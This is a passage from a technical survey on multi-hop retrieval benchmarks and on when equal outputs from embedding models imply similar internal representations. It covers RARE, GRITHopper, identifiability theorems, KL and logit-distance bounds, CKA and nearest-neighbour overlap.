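Like ordinary benchmarks, *RARE* runs a single search per question. The model succeeds if its top ten results contain all the required facts. Each required fact is one hop, and any passage that states it counts. Each of the four collections has between 3,200 and 4,100 passages, and between 104 and 214 questions for each number of hops.

| Complete evidence in the top ten (%) | 1 hop | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops |
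|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance: Qwen3-8B | 90.1 | 59.4 | 32.4 | 8.5 |
| Finance: OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 90.1 | 47.6 | 24.7 | 11.1 |
| Wikipedia: Qwen3-8B | 100.0 | 96.0 | 84.9 | 66.4 |
| Wikipedia: OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 100.0 | 92.0 | 83.0 | 62.9 |

At four hops, Qwen3-8B's score varies by 58 points across collections. The finance collection consists of annual reports from six technology companies, and much of the wording is repeated across these reports. The average cosine similarity between two passages is 0.35 in this collection and 0.09 in the Wikipedia collection. *RARE* attributes the low finance score to near-duplicates, which fill the top ten results with the same fact and leave no room for the other facts. Comparing one-hop questions from one collection with four-hop questions from another would therefore confuse the effect of the collection with the effect of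 adding hops.

In finance, the prediction for independent hops fails mainly because each fact is harder to find in a four-hop question than in a one-hop question. A one-hop score of 0.901 predicts 0.66 at four hops, but Qwen3-8B's actual score is 0.085. It retrieves only 57.8% of the required facts on the four-hop questions, and $0.578^4$ is 0.11, close to the actual score. On Wikipedia, the model retrieves 83.6% of the facts at four hops. Independent misses would give a score of 0.49, but the actual score is 0.66 because the misses are concentrated on fewer questions.

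Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's model look like the pair in the invented example. In finance, each retrieves the required passage for 137 of 152 one-hop questions, and at two hops Qwen3-8B leads by 20 questions out of 170. However, Qwen3-8B already ranks the required passage higher at one hop, with an nDCG@10 of 0.754 against 0.713, so its lead at two hops may be the same difference under a stricter requirement. The two models are also much closer on Wikipedia. At four hops in finance, both succeed so rarely (13 and 17 times out of 153) that their apparent tie is uninformative, as a tie near 100% would be.

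Three other models are a better case. On the one-hop Wikipedia questions, they have the same success rate, the same nDCG@10 and the same average reciprocal rank (0.988):

| Wikipedia | nDCG@10 at 1 hop | 1 hop (%) | 2 hops (%) | 3 hops (%) | 4 hops (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.991 | 100.0 | 95.4 | 84.3 | 73.6 |
| E5-Large | 0.991 | 100.0 | 93.7 | 76.1 | 56.4 |
| BGE-M3 | 0.991 | 100.0 | 94.3 | 75.5 | 47.9 |

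Qwen3-4B and BGE-M3 differ by 26 points at four hops. Even if their successes were unrelated, the 95% interval for that difference would be about 15 to 37 points. E5-Large and BGE-M3 differ by 12 questions out of 140, which could be chance. None of the three models failed any of the 214 one-hop questions, so the one-hop test may hide small differences between them. But their true one-hop failure rates are probably below 1.4%, and if hops fail independently, a model below that rate would still succeed on at least 94% of four-hop questions. Small one-hop differences that compound over four hops therefore can't explain the 26-point gap.

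These examples come from many possible comparisons, since nine models form 36 pairs and there are four collections. The widest gap among them therefore probably overstates the true difference. A researcher who picks a pair for its wide gap should confirm the result on new questions.

The four-hop questions also may not test chaining. *RARE* acknowledges that some of its deeper questions read like lists. One asks which Nvidia executives are in a certain group, what form their pay mainly takes, what the maximum payout is and how the chief executive's pay compares. Each part can be looked up without the answer to the one before. Such questions are hard because a single query vector has to be close to several passages at once. BGE-M3 may be worse than Qwen3-4B at encoding a question with several topics, even if the two models arrange the passages alike. Splitting each question into one-hop questions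 would help to test this. If both models then find every passage, the difference lies in how they encode the combined question.

### Searching again after each find

Other systems search once per hop. Erker, Reimers and Gurevych (2025), in *GRITHopper*, encode the question together with the passages found so far and use the resulting vector to search for the next passage:

$$E(q, p_1, \dots, p_n) \rightarrow E(p_{n+1}).$$

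Here $q$ is the question, $p_1$ to $p_n$ are the passages already found, and $E$ is the encoder. In the main test, a hop succeeds if the correct passage ranks first. The evaluation continues to the next hop only after a success, so a failure at hop two also counts as a failure at hops three and four. The scores are still comparable to complete-evidence scores, because success at hop four requires all four passages.

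The researchers built GRITHopper by training an older model, GRITLM, further on multi-hop questions and claims. They tested both models on MultiHop-RAG, a benchmark they had not used before, including in GRITHopper's training data. They also tried a variant in which GPT-4o writes a new search query at each hop and GRITLM encodes it.

| Success up to this hop (%) | Hop 1 | Hop 2 | Hop 3 | Hop 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
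| GRITHopper | 77.0 | 55.9 | 27.9 | 18.6 |
| GRITLM | 78.2 | 27.2 | 4.9 | 2.5 |
| GRITLM, queries by GPT-4o | 67.2 | 47.3 | 19.8 | 8.5 |

GRITHopper and GRITLM are close at the first hop, where GRITLM leads by 28 of 2,255 questions, or 1.2 points. Even if the two models' successes were unrelated, the 90% interval for that lead would reach only about 3.3 points. At the second hop, GRITHopper leads by 29 points. After a correct first passage, it finds the second 73% of the time, compared with 35% for GRITLM. The second-hop gap can't be a magnified one-hop difference, since that difference favored GRITLM.

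The percentages imply that the set of questions shrinks along each row, with hop three covering only the 1,176 questions that need at least three passages and hop four only the 398 that need four. Part of the decline may therefore come from harder questions rather than greater depth. Following the same 398 questions from the first hop to the fourth would remove this problem. The two models can still be compared fairly at a given hop, because both receive the same questions.

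Training probably explains the gap. GRITLM was trained to retrieve from the question alone, so a question followed by a passage is an unfamiliar kind of input. The row with GPT-4o supports this. Only the queries differ from those of GRITLM alone, while the passage vectors are the same, yet success at the second hop rises from 27% to 47% despite a worse first hop. So at least some of GRITLM's weakness must come from how it forms the next query. But on MuSiQue, a benchmark of questions with two to four hops, the same change lowers the second-hop score from 57.5% to 48.5%, so GPT-4o's queries aren't always better.

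The two models' scores diverge at later hops on some datasets but not on others. On the fact-checking dataset HoVer, GRITHopper and GRITLM differ by one question out of 1,885 at the first hop and by 7.7 points at the third. GRITHopper's training included HoVer, which gives it an advantage there. Its training did not include MoreHopQA, where GRITLM leads by 1.8 points at the first hop and 1.6 at the second. A researcher who tested only on MoreHopQA would have concluded that the two models behave alike.

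Training also matters in the image-search experiments by Chen and colleagues, which vary the hop count within fixed collections of pictures. Their retriever succeeds on 99.7% of one-hop queries, 90.0% of two-hop queries and 76.3% of three-hop queries. If the hops were independent, it would succeed on about 99% of both two-hop and three-hop queries. The collections contain dead ends, pictures that fit the next step but lead nowhere, so longer searches require the model to backtrack. A version trained only on three-hop queries reaches 48.0% at three hops, so two models can evidently score differently because their developers used different mixtures of hop counts. Adding one more object to each picture lowers the first version's three-hop score from 76.3% to 52.2%, so the number of distractors has to stay the same at every hop count.

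### Bridge and comparison questions

A ladder changes both how many documents a question needs and whether one document is required to find another. HotpotQA makes it possible to separate these changes because it has two types of question that both need at least two pieces of evidence. A bridge question, such as the one about Andrew Wood, does not name the subject of one piece, so the other is needed to find it. A comparison question names both subjects, for example by asking which of two bands formed first.

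*StratRAG* (Patodiya, 2026) tested a combination of BM25 and a small embedding model on 200 questions derived from HotpotQA, each with 15 candidate documents. The top two results contained 67% of the relevant documents for bridge questions and 88% for comparison questions. The first relevant document ranked near the top for both types (mean reciprocal rank of 0.93 and 0.97), so the loss on bridge questions comes mostly from the second relevant document. The exact difference is uncertain because there were only 17 comparison questions and a keyword rule assigned the types.

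The experiment by Nguy is much larger and shows the same pattern from another angle. Two systems started from the same BM25-type ranking and had the same limits on the number and total length of passages. One took the next passages in the ranking. The other used part of its allowance for passages linked to the best results. Across 7,405 questions, the linked version found the complete evidence 58.3% of the time and the plain version 34.5%. The paired difference is

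$$\frac{1{,}952 - 192}{7{,}405} = 23.8 \text{ points},$$

because the linked version succeeded alone on 1,952 questions and the plain version on 192. The gain was 28.7 points on the bridge questions and 4.2 on the comparison questions. Nguy had fixed a margin of 3 points in advance, and the lower end of the adjusted interval for comparison questions was 1.8, so that result counts as inconclusive. Random neighbors in place of the real links did worse by 16.5 points overall, which suggests that the links themselves matter. Nguy withholds the details of how the system divides its allowance, so other researchers can't repeat the retrieval.

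The ranking was the same in both systems, but their complete-evidence scores differ by 24 points. A test of two retrieval models therefore has to use the same search procedure for both. Separating bridge questions from comparison questions is also useful in such a test. If the models' scores differ on bridge questions but not on comparison questions, the trouble is with the hidden link. If they differ on both, one model may be worse at handling questions with two subjects.

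The vectors may not encode the link between the passages a question needs. Dury trained a small network on pairs of passages that serve as evidence for the same question, and used it to reorder BGE-large's top 100 results. The share of needed passages in the top five rose from 83.1% to 91.6% on HotpotQA and from 38.7% to 48.8% on MuSiQue. These scores don't show how performance changes with the number of hops, because the two datasets have different documents and MuSiQue's average mixes questions with two, three and four hops.

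The network's training data included the pairs that belong to the test questions. When Dury trained it only on pairs from other questions, it scored 83.2% on HotpotQA, no better than before, and its score on MuSiQue fell to 31.0%. It had memorized which passages go together and had learned little that carries over to new pairs. In *Predictive Associative Memory*, Dury (2026) tested the same idea on synthetic data by training a network on events that occurred close together in time. For linked events from different settings, the network's top 20 results contained 42% of the correct ones, while ranking by cosine found none. This network, too, recalled links only from situations in its training data.

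A retrieval model could gain an advantage in the same way if its training data included the benchmark's passages together. GRITLM's training, for example, included HotpotQA. A ladder built from documents newer than both models would rule this out.

### When two models stay together

Similar scores at every hop count are weak evidence of shared structure. In *RARE*'s finance collection, E5-Mistral and OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large have nearly the same nDCG@10 on one-hop questions (0.720 and 0.713), and their complete-evidence scores stay within about 4 points of each other up to four hops. The two models may still succeed on different questions, so the query-by-query comparison from the previous section is needed at each hop count. Even success on the same questions would not show how each model arrives at its results.

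Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest example of this in *Inside the Loop*, although their models don't retrieve documents. They gave small transformers a shuffled list of arrows that join 16 nodes in a circle, a starting node and a number of hops. The model had to output the node at the end of the walk. One type of model applies the same block of four layers eight times, and the other has 32 separate layers. At a learning rate that suits both, the looped model solved the task in all five training runs and the 32-layer model in four of five. Solving it meant reaching at least 80% accuracy for every number of hops from 1 to 15, which is a looser standard than a tie within a margin.

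The researchers then looked for the layer at which each intermediate node became readable. They trained a linear probe for every layer and hop, and subtracted the accuracy of a control probe trained on shuffled labels. A node counted as readable if the difference was at least 0.5. Both models gave the right answers on four-hop walks, but their nodes became readable at very different points. In the looped model, the nodes became readable one after another, with the final node readable during the fourth to sixth pass through the block. In the 32-layer model, no node after the start was readable before layer 25, with one exception in one run, and then all of them became readable within a few layers.

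Runs of the same design can also differ. Three runs of a model that repeats a two-layer block 16 times had an accuracy of at least 95% on eight-hop walks. In two of them, about one more node became readable with each pass. In the third, the final node was readable by the tenth pass, but nodes two to seven never were. This run may have computed the same steps in a form that the linear probes couldn't read. Sesodia and colleagues also altered the looped model's internal states during the walk, and the answers changed accordingly, which is evidence that the model uses those states.

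The task contains a shortcut that a ladder should exclude. On a circle of 16 nodes, 15 hops forward lead to the same place as one hop back, so no question needs more than eight steps. The researchers therefore trained new models on circles of 32 nodes, where 15 hops take 15 steps. The 32-layer model never got beyond one hop in three runs. The looped model reached six hops in one run, one hop in another and none in the third. Three runs per model are too few to show how much better the looped design is on long walks, but the two designs, which had both solved the shorter task, no longer performed alike.

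## What equal outputs imply about internal vectors

The looped and 32-layer transformers solved the same task by different internal steps, so correct answers alone don't determine what happens inside a model. But a retrieval model also gives every query–document pair a score. If two models agree on all of these scores, their vectors must be closely related. We can infer less about the vectors when the outputs agree less closely.

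### When every score is equal

Let model A encode query $q$ as $u(q)$ and document $d$ as $v(d)$, and let model B encode them as $u'(q)$ and $v'(d)$. All vectors have $m$ numbers. Suppose that both models give every pair the same score,

$$u(q)\cdot v(d) = u'(q)\cdot v'(d),$$

and that each model's query vectors span the space, which means that no direction is at right angles to all of them. Suppose the same of the document vectors.

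Take $m$ documents whose vectors in B are linearly independent. Let $V'$ be the matrix that has these vectors as its rows, and let $V$ hold the same documents' vectors in A. Equal scores then mean that $V u(q) = V' u'(q)$, so

$$u'(q) = M u(q), \qquad M = V'^{-1}V.$$

$M$ depends only on the chosen documents, so one matrix converts every query. It is invertible because the converted queries span the space. Substituting $Mu(q)$ into the first equation gives $u(q)\cdot v(d) = u(q)\cdot M^\top v'(d)$ for every query. Since the queries span the space, this is possible only if

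$$v'(d) = (M^\top)^{-1} v(d).$$

Queries and documents therefore undergo opposite changes. If $M$ doubles the first coordinate of every query, it halves the first coordinate of every document. A query at (1, 1) moves to (2, 1), a document at (3, 1) moves to (1.5, 1), and the score stays at 4. But the distances between documents change, so two models could return identical results for every query even though their document vectors have different nearest neighbours.

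If one encoder encodes both queries and documents, a text has the same vector $x$ in either role. Then $Mx = (M^\top)^{-1}x$ for every text, so $M^\top M = I$, and $M$ can only rotate or reflect. This argument doesn't cover models that put an instruction before the query, since the same text then has two vectors.

For those models, the fixed length of the vectors can replace the shared encoder. In *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning*, Gupta, Kansal and colleagues (2026) studied models that match images with captions and use a separate encoder for each. They proved that if all vectors have length 1 and one side's vectors are varied enough, $M$ must again be a rotation or reflection. Each vector $x$ supplies one equation, $x^\top(M^\top M - I)x = 0$, and the symmetric matrix $M^\top M - I$ has $m(m+1)/2$ unknown entries. With 1,024 dimensions, the proof needs at least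 524,800 different vectors. BRIGHT has far fewer queries, but an encoder can produce a vector for any text.

Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, prove the linear result for the last layer of a language model. The final hidden state $\gamma(x)$ takes the place of the query vector, and the rows of the output matrix $\Lambda$, one per word in the vocabulary, take the place of the documents. Their Theorem 2.1 assumes that both models have the same width $d$, that the output layer has no added constants, that the hidden states span the space, and that both output matrices have rank $d$. If $\Lambda_*\gamma_*(x) = \Lambda\gamma(x)$ for every input, there is exactly one invertible matrix $A$ with

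$$\gamma_*(x) = A^{-\top}\gamma(x), \qquad \Lambda_* = \Lambda A^\top.$$

This $A$ is the matrix $(M^\top)^{-1}$ from above.

Two extensions of the theorem are useful for retrieval. In one, the two models' scores for each query differ by a constant factor, which may vary between queries. The result still holds once each query vector is rescaled. In the other, the models agree only on the softmax probabilities computed from the scores. Each query's scores may then differ by a constant between the models, and all the document vectors may be shifted by the same vector. Neither change affects a ranking by dot product.

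### How the assumptions hold up

A benchmark may have too few queries to span the embedding space. BRIGHT has 1,384 queries, while SFR-Embedding-Mistral's vectors have 4,096 dimensions. Even if another model of that width gave exactly the same scores on all of BRIGHT, at least 2,712 directions of the document vectors would remain undetermined. A researcher who wants to use the theorem should score many more texts than the benchmark contains, which is easy because the texts don't need labels.

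The models may also differ in width, as mxbai and OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large do. In Gupta and colleagues' version, which allows for this, the narrower model's vectors for one side, say the queries, map into the wider space. The document vectors, however, are determined only within the part of that space that the queries reach.

The hardest assumption to meet is exact equality, since separately trained models never produce identical scores. Lee and Kondor show that nearly equal scores imply a nearly linear relation, with an error that depends on how widely the documents spread. Expressed per document, their bound is

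$$\text{error in the query vectors} \;\le\; \frac{\delta}{s},$$

where $\delta$ is the typical difference between the two models' scores and $s$ is the typical size of the document vectors along the direction in which they extend least (all three are root mean squares). In the best case, documents of length 1 spread evenly over 1,024 dimensions, and $s$ is 1/32. A typical score difference of 0.01 then allows an error of up to 0.32, which is already a third of a vector's length. If the documents hardly extend in some direction and $s$ is 0.005, the bound is 2 and has no practical value. Two models can disagree completely about where queries lie along such a direction, and the scores would hardly show it.

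### When only the rankings are equal

A ranking shows which document in each pair is closer to the query. On a sphere, each such comparison confines the query to one half of the surface. Suppose four documents lie on a circle at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. Every query between 0 and 45 degrees produces the ranking 0, 90, 270, 180. With 100 evenly spaced documents, the range of positions that produce the same ranking shrinks from 45 degrees to 1.8.

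Coda and Arias-Castro (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Ordinal Spherical Multidimensional Scaling*, prove that as the points become denser, complete rankings determine all positions in the limit, up to a rotation or reflection. This holds even in the retrieval setting, where each query ranks the documents but the documents are not compared with each other. In three or more dimensions, a query can be located among documents with known positions if the documents densely fill some patch of the sphere, but on a circle they must fill half of it. *Some Theory for Ordinal Embedding* (2015) has a similar result for points in ordinary space, where comparisons of distances also leave the overall scale undetermined.

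Agreement in rankings can therefore be strong evidence, in principle, that two models represent content alike, even though the same ranking can come from different scores. But the theorem requires both models to rank the whole collection, and a benchmark covers only the top of the list for a few hundred queries. With a finite number of documents, a query vector can always move a little without changing its ranking. If only the top ten agree, the vectors of lower-ranked documents can also move, as long as those documents stay out of the top ten.

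### When both models are simply right

Benchmarks with one relevant document per query can give two models equal scores even if the models arrange the documents differently. Suppose model A places documents 1 to 4 at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and model B swaps the positions of documents 2 and 3. In both models, each query lies 5 degrees counterclockwise from its relevant document. The relevant document has a cosine similarity of 0.996 with the query, and the next closest document has 0.087, so both models rank the relevant document first for every query and have a perfect nDCG@10.

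No affine map converts A's document vectors into B's. An affine map sends the midpoint of two points to the midpoint of their images. In A, the centre of the circle is the midpoint of documents 1 and 3 and also of documents 2 and 4. In B, the midpoint of documents 1 and 3 is (0.5, 0.5), while that of documents 2 and 4 is (−0.5, −0.5), so the map would have to send the centre to both points. The best affine fit by least squares leaves half of the variance unexplained and puts documents 1 and 4 at one point and documents 2 and 3 at another.

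The full rankings do reveal the difference:

| Query for | Order in A | Order in B |
|---|---|---|
| Document 1 | 1, 2, 4, 3 | 1, 3, 4, 2 |
| Document 2 | 2, 3, 1, 4 | 2, 4, 3, 1 |
| Document 3 | 3, 4, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1, 4 |
| Document 4 | 4, 1, 3, 2 | 4, 1, 2, 3 |

The top results are identical, but the second result differs for three of the four queries, so the average Jaccard similarity of the top two is 0.5. Comparing the lists would reveal this difference, which the benchmark did not detect, provided that the comparison includes more than the relevant documents.

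The swap also changes what a linear probe can detect. If documents 1 and 2 are about medicine and documents 3 and 4 are about law, a straight line separates the two subjects in A. In B, the medical documents are at opposite ends of one diameter and the legal documents are at opposite ends of another, so no straight line can separate the two subjects.

Such a rearrangement is easy in two dimensions. Some affine map can move three points on a circle, or 1,025 points in general position in 1,024 dimensions, to any chosen positions. The contradiction therefore needs at least four points in two dimensions and 1,026 in 1,024 dimensions. Real collections have far more documents, or groups of related documents, so such rearrangements are possible, but this doesn't show whether training produces them. Equal average scores are weaker evidence than equal outputs, because the two models may succeed on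 different queries.

### Which kind of closeness carries over

Training would not remove the difference between A and B. In both models, each query has one document each at 5, 85, 95 and 175 degrees, so the InfoNCE loss is exactly the same. At a temperature of 0.01, this loss is below $10^{-39}$, so training has practically nothing left to reduce.

The example follows a construction by Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* They consider models that compute probabilities from dot products,

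$$p(y\mid x) = \frac{e^{f(x)\cdot g(y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{f(x)\cdot g(y')}},$$

where $f(x)$ is the vector of the input and $g(y)$ that of a possible output. If two such models have exactly equal probabilities and their vectors span the space, an invertible linear map connects them, as in the theorem by Lee and Kondor. Nielsen and colleagues asked whether *nearly* equal probabilities are enough.

They are not, if one measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log(p/p')$ over outputs drawn from the first model. The proof starts from one model and swaps clusters of inputs together with their output vectors to make the second. It then lengthens the output vectors of both models. Each model becomes more certain of the right answer, and the probabilities of all the wrong answers, which are the only ones on which the models differ, shrink towards zero. The KL divergence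 shrinks with them, but the input vectors never move. A simulation shows this happening:

| Length of the output vectors | KL divergence | Mean canonical correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

A mean canonical correlation of 1 would indicate an exact linear relation, but these models have essentially no linear relation. The theorem also shows that two models can both come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible loss and still have unrelated vectors.

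The researchers saw something similar in image classifiers they trained on CIFAR-10, a set of pictures in ten classes. Two training runs ended with test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but the mean canonical correlation between their vectors was 0.55. In one run, the trucks lay between the cars and the ships, and in the other, between the cars and the horses. The KL divergence between the two models was about 1.1, so they performed about equally well but did not assign nearly equal probabilities. Their vectors also had only two dimensions, which left each of the ten classes room for few neighbours.

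The theory fits retrieval models well in one respect, because InfoNCE is a softmax over documents and a collection usually has far more documents than the vectors have dimensions, as the construction requires. Dividing the scores by a temperature of 0.01 has the same effect as making the document vectors 100 times as long, so the KL divergence is least informative when the softmax is sharp.

Other measures of closeness between outputs do limit how much the internal vectors can differ. The 2025 paper defines a distance that compares log-probabilities, rescaled by how much they vary, so that a disagreement about unlikely outputs counts fully. If this distance is at most $\varepsilon$, a measure of how far the vectors are from a linear relation is at most $2m\varepsilon$, where $m$ is the number of dimensions. Because the measure's useful range ends at 1, this bound is informative for 1,024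 dimensions only when $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.0005. The CIFAR-10 models were too far apart for the bound to be informative.

*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler measure, the root-mean-square difference between the two models' raw scores after centring. When this distance is small, the models' internal vectors must again be related almost linearly, unless the scores hardly vary in some direction. The distance is large in the four-document example, where document 2 scores 0.087 in A and −0.996 in B on the query for document 1.

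They also worked out when a small KL divergence guarantees a small difference in scores. If no output has a probability below $\tau$, then

$$(\text{score distance})^2 \le \frac{4(\log\tau)^2}{\tau}\times\text{KL}.$$

With a million documents, $\tau$ is at most one in a million, so the factor is at least 760 million. For the bound on the squared distance to fall to 1, the two models' KL divergence would have to be around $10^{-9}$.

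Their experiments concern distillation, in which a student model is trained to imitate a teacher. On a synthetic task with seven classes, all students matched the teacher's accuracy of 0.999. Their mean canonical correlation with the teacher was 0.58 if they had been trained to match its probabilities, by minimising the KL divergence, and 0.999 if they had been trained to match its raw scores. On bird pictures, the students trained on probabilities classified the birds more accurately than the others, but linear classifiers could recover attributes such as crest colour from their vectors only slightly better than chance. For one type of student trained on raw scores, the linear classifiers came within 17 percentage points of their result on the teacher's vectors.

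Developers also distil retrieval models, so this suggests checking whether one model in a tied pair was trained on the other's outputs, and on what kind. If it learned from the other's raw scores, their vectors are probably linearly related. If it learned only from probabilities over a few candidates, equal results are much weaker evidence of such a relation. However, Nielsen and colleagues didn't test retrieval models, and a retriever's fixed vector length rules out some of the ways their student models could differ from the teacher.

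### Why trained models may still agree

These constructions show what is possible, and training may favour particular solutions. Gupta and colleagues give a reason to expect agreement between contrastively trained models. The score that minimises the InfoNCE loss is

$$s^*(x,y) = \log\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)} + C,$$

which depends only on how often the two items occur together in the training data, compared with chance. Two models that reach this optimum on the same data must have the same scores up to a constant. Under an assumption about how developers filter their data, this remains true for different datasets.

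A rotation can bring together the vectors of two separately trained image–caption models, such as OpenAI's CLIP and a version trained on the public dataset LAION-400M. After each model's mean vector was subtracted, a rotation fitted only on pictures raised the average cosine between the two models' vectors for the same picture from near zero to between 0.8 and 0.9. The same rotation also brought the two models' caption vectors much closer together. The theorem about equal scores predicts this result, which would be surprising if the models' concepts were arranged in unrelated ways.

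Text retrieval differs from this set-up in important ways. A dot product of 1,024-number vectors can only approximate the ideal score, and two models may approximate it differently. Developers also choose irrelevant documents that closely resemble the relevant one, which changes the optimum, and each developer chooses them differently. Gupta and colleagues tested their rotation mainly on recognizing classes such as cat and dog breeds, and acknowledge that they haven't established gains for fine-grained retrieval. Distinguishing near-duplicates in a large collection is a much stricter test than recognizing breeds, as the low overlap between the models' top-ten results showed.

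### Same function, different hidden layers

Equal output constrains an encoder's earlier layers even less than its final vectors. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) analyzes a network with two linear layers, whose output is $W_2W_1x$ and whose hidden vector is $h = W_1x$. For any invertible matrix $Q$, replacing $W_1$ by $QW_1$ and $W_2$ by $W_2Q^{-1}$ leaves every output unchanged. The hidden vectors become $Qh$, so the similarities between them can change.

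A linear map could still undo $Q$. But the hidden layer can also carry information about the input that the output layer ignores, and two networks can differ in how much of it they keep. No linear map can recover information that a network has discarded. Braun and colleagues could even arrange the hidden vectors in the shape of an elephant while the network still solved its task. Conversely, changing only $W_2$ gives a different function with the same hidden vectors. When Braun and colleagues used linear regression to predict one network's hidden vectors from another's, success depended more on which type of solution each network used than on whether the two computed the same function.

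They then found that requiring robustness to noise in the weights ties the hidden vectors to the task. Requiring good performance on new data or robustness to noise in the input does not, since both depend only on the product $W_2W_1$. For example, suppose a network with one hidden unit computes $b\cdot a\cdot x$, with $ab = 6$. The weights (1, 6), (2, 3) and $(\sqrt6, \sqrt6)$ all give the output $6x$. If each weight receives random noise of the same variance, the expected error grows with $a^2 + b^2$, which is 37, 13 and 12 respectively. The error is smallest when the weights are equal, which determines the hidden value except for its sign. In larger networks, the training data likewise determine the pairwise similarities between hidden vectors in the most robust solutions, so the hidden vectors of any two such solutions differ only by a rotation or reflection.

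The proof doesn't cover nonlinear networks, but they behaved similarly in experiments. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 1,024 hidden units on handwritten digits, then changed its hidden activations until they formed a picture of two elephants, without changing any predicted class on the training set. They also rewrote eight trained networks without changing their outputs at all, for example by adding unused units or rescaling existing ones. Noise in the weights harmed the rewritten networks sooner than the originals. It did less harm to networks with duplicated units than to the other rewritten ones because the noise partly averaged out.

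A retrieval model's final vector has less freedom than a hidden layer, because nothing trainable comes after it. The dot product is fixed, and unit length or a shared encoder removes most of the remaining freedom. The result suggests that two models with identical scores may still have quite different middle layers. Training might narrow the difference, since weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, pushes networks towards robust solutions. One could test this by adding small random changes to both models' weights and measuring how quickly their scores fall. If one model's score falls much faster, it probably uses a different kind of solution. If both hold up equally well, that is at most a mild reason to expect similar layers, because no theorem covers networks of this size.

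### From the vectors back to the output

Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, compare models by the information their vectors contain. Let $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ be two models' vectors for an input $X$, and let $Y$ be the answer to some task. They call the models functionally similar for that task if anyone who knows one model's vector learns nothing more about the answer from the other's, which means that the conditional mutual informations $I(Z_2;Y\mid Z_1)$ and $I(Z_1;Y\mid Z_2)$ are both zero. Representational similarity is the same condition with $X$ in place of $Y$. If both vectors contain the same information about the input, they also contain the same information about anything that can be computed from it, so representational similarity implies functional similarity for every such task. Functional similarity on one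 task does not imply representational similarity, because two models can both keep what the task needs and discard different parts of the rest. One retrieval model might keep a text's date and another its tone, and a benchmark that depends on neither would not distinguish them.

How easily a predictor can extract the information matters in practice, so Almudévar and Ortega define both kinds of similarity relative to a set of permitted predictors, such as linear ones. Models A and B in the four-document example are similar if any function is permitted, because either model's vector identifies the document, but not if only affine maps are permitted.

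Agreement on a fine-grained task also implies agreement on coarser ones. If two models' vectors are equally informative about which passage answers a question, they are equally informative about the passage's subject, but the reverse need not hold. Agreement on a benchmark with many near-duplicates is therefore better evidence of shared structure than agreement on one that only requires finding the right topic, as long as the models succeed on the same queries.

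Almudévar and Ortega tested their account on 58 image classifiers and 12,459 pairs of layers. They counted a pair as functionally similar if one model's vectors, after conversion by a small trained layer, kept more than 95% of the other model's accuracy. As representational similarity approached its maximum, the share of functionally similar pairs approached 100%, but many pairs with low representational similarity were functionally similar too. On CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes form 20 broader groups, functional similarity was almost always at least as high for the groups as for the classes. The experiments included no transformers or text, and compared layers only between networks of the same general type.

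In retrieval, agreement in vectors implies agreement in output only under an extra condition. In this account, a new predictor may be trained on each model's vectors, whereas a retrieval model always applies the same dot product. A linear predictor could easily adjust for vectors stretched along one axis, but stretching can change a ranking, as the first section showed. Two models can therefore agree perfectly on a measure that ignores stretching and still return different results.

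## Comparing the shape of two embedding spaces

CKA and nearest-neighbour overlap are both sensitive to stretching, so they are better guides to retrieval than measures that permit any linear map. Both compare how the two models arrange the same texts. Neither requires a map between the models, so the models can differ in embedding width.

### CKA and nearest-neighbour overlap

Take $n$ texts and subtract each model's mean vector from its embeddings. Let $x_i$ be the resulting vector of text $i$ in model A and $y_i$ its vector in model B. The dot products $K_{ij} = x_i\cdot x_j$ and $L_{ij} = y_i\cdot y_j$ form one table per model, and linear CKA is the cosine between the two tables:

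$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{ij} K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij} K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{ij} L_{ij}^2}}.$$

CKA is 1 if one table is a positive multiple of the other. Rotating a space doesn't change CKA because it doesn't change the dot products. Uniform scaling cancels out, and subtracting the mean removes shifts. For 10,000 texts, each table has 100 million entries. An equivalent formula, $\|X^\top Y\|_F^2 / (\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F)$, avoids building these tables. Here $X$ and $Y$ hold one text per row, and $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of a matrix's squared entries.

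For nearest-neighbour overlap, one lists the $k$ texts with the highest cosine similarity to text $i$ in each model, $N_k^A(i)$ and $N_k^B(i)$, and averages the share that the lists have in common:

$$\mathrm{overlap}_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_k^A(i)\cap N_k^B(i)|}{k}.$$

This measure stays the same as long as the same texts remain among the nearest $k$. Unlike CKA, it is sensitive to adding a constant vector to every embedding, because that changes the angles between texts. Some papers instead use the Jaccard similarity of the two lists of neighbors.

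The two measures can disagree because CKA gives most weight to the directions in which the embeddings vary most. Suppose two models share one direction with a variance of 20, and each also has 100 directions with a variance of 1 that are unrelated to the other model's. The shared direction accounts for only 17% of each model's variance, but CKA squares the variances, so with many texts the score is $400/(400+100) = 0.8$. A text's ten nearest neighbours depend mostly on the other 100 directions, so they would hardly overlap between the two models. A high CKA can therefore mean that the models share one broad distinction, such as the language of a text, and little else. This may partly explain why bge-large and mxbai have a CKA of 0.98 but often retrieve different documents.

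The sample should contain both queries and documents, each embedded with the prompt used for it in practice. Rotating all of model B's query vectors but not its document vectors would change B's rankings, but it would not change CKA computed on the queries alone or on the documents alone.

### What unrelated models score

In the four-document example from the previous section, where two models place the same documents on a circle in different orders, CKA is 0.5. Each model's table contains 1 for a document with itself, −1 for documents at opposite ends of a diameter and 0 for all other pairs. The opposite pairs are different in the two models, so only the four diagonal entries contribute to the numerator, which is 4. The squared entries of each table add up to 8, so the denominator is 8 and CKA is $4/8 = 0.5$.

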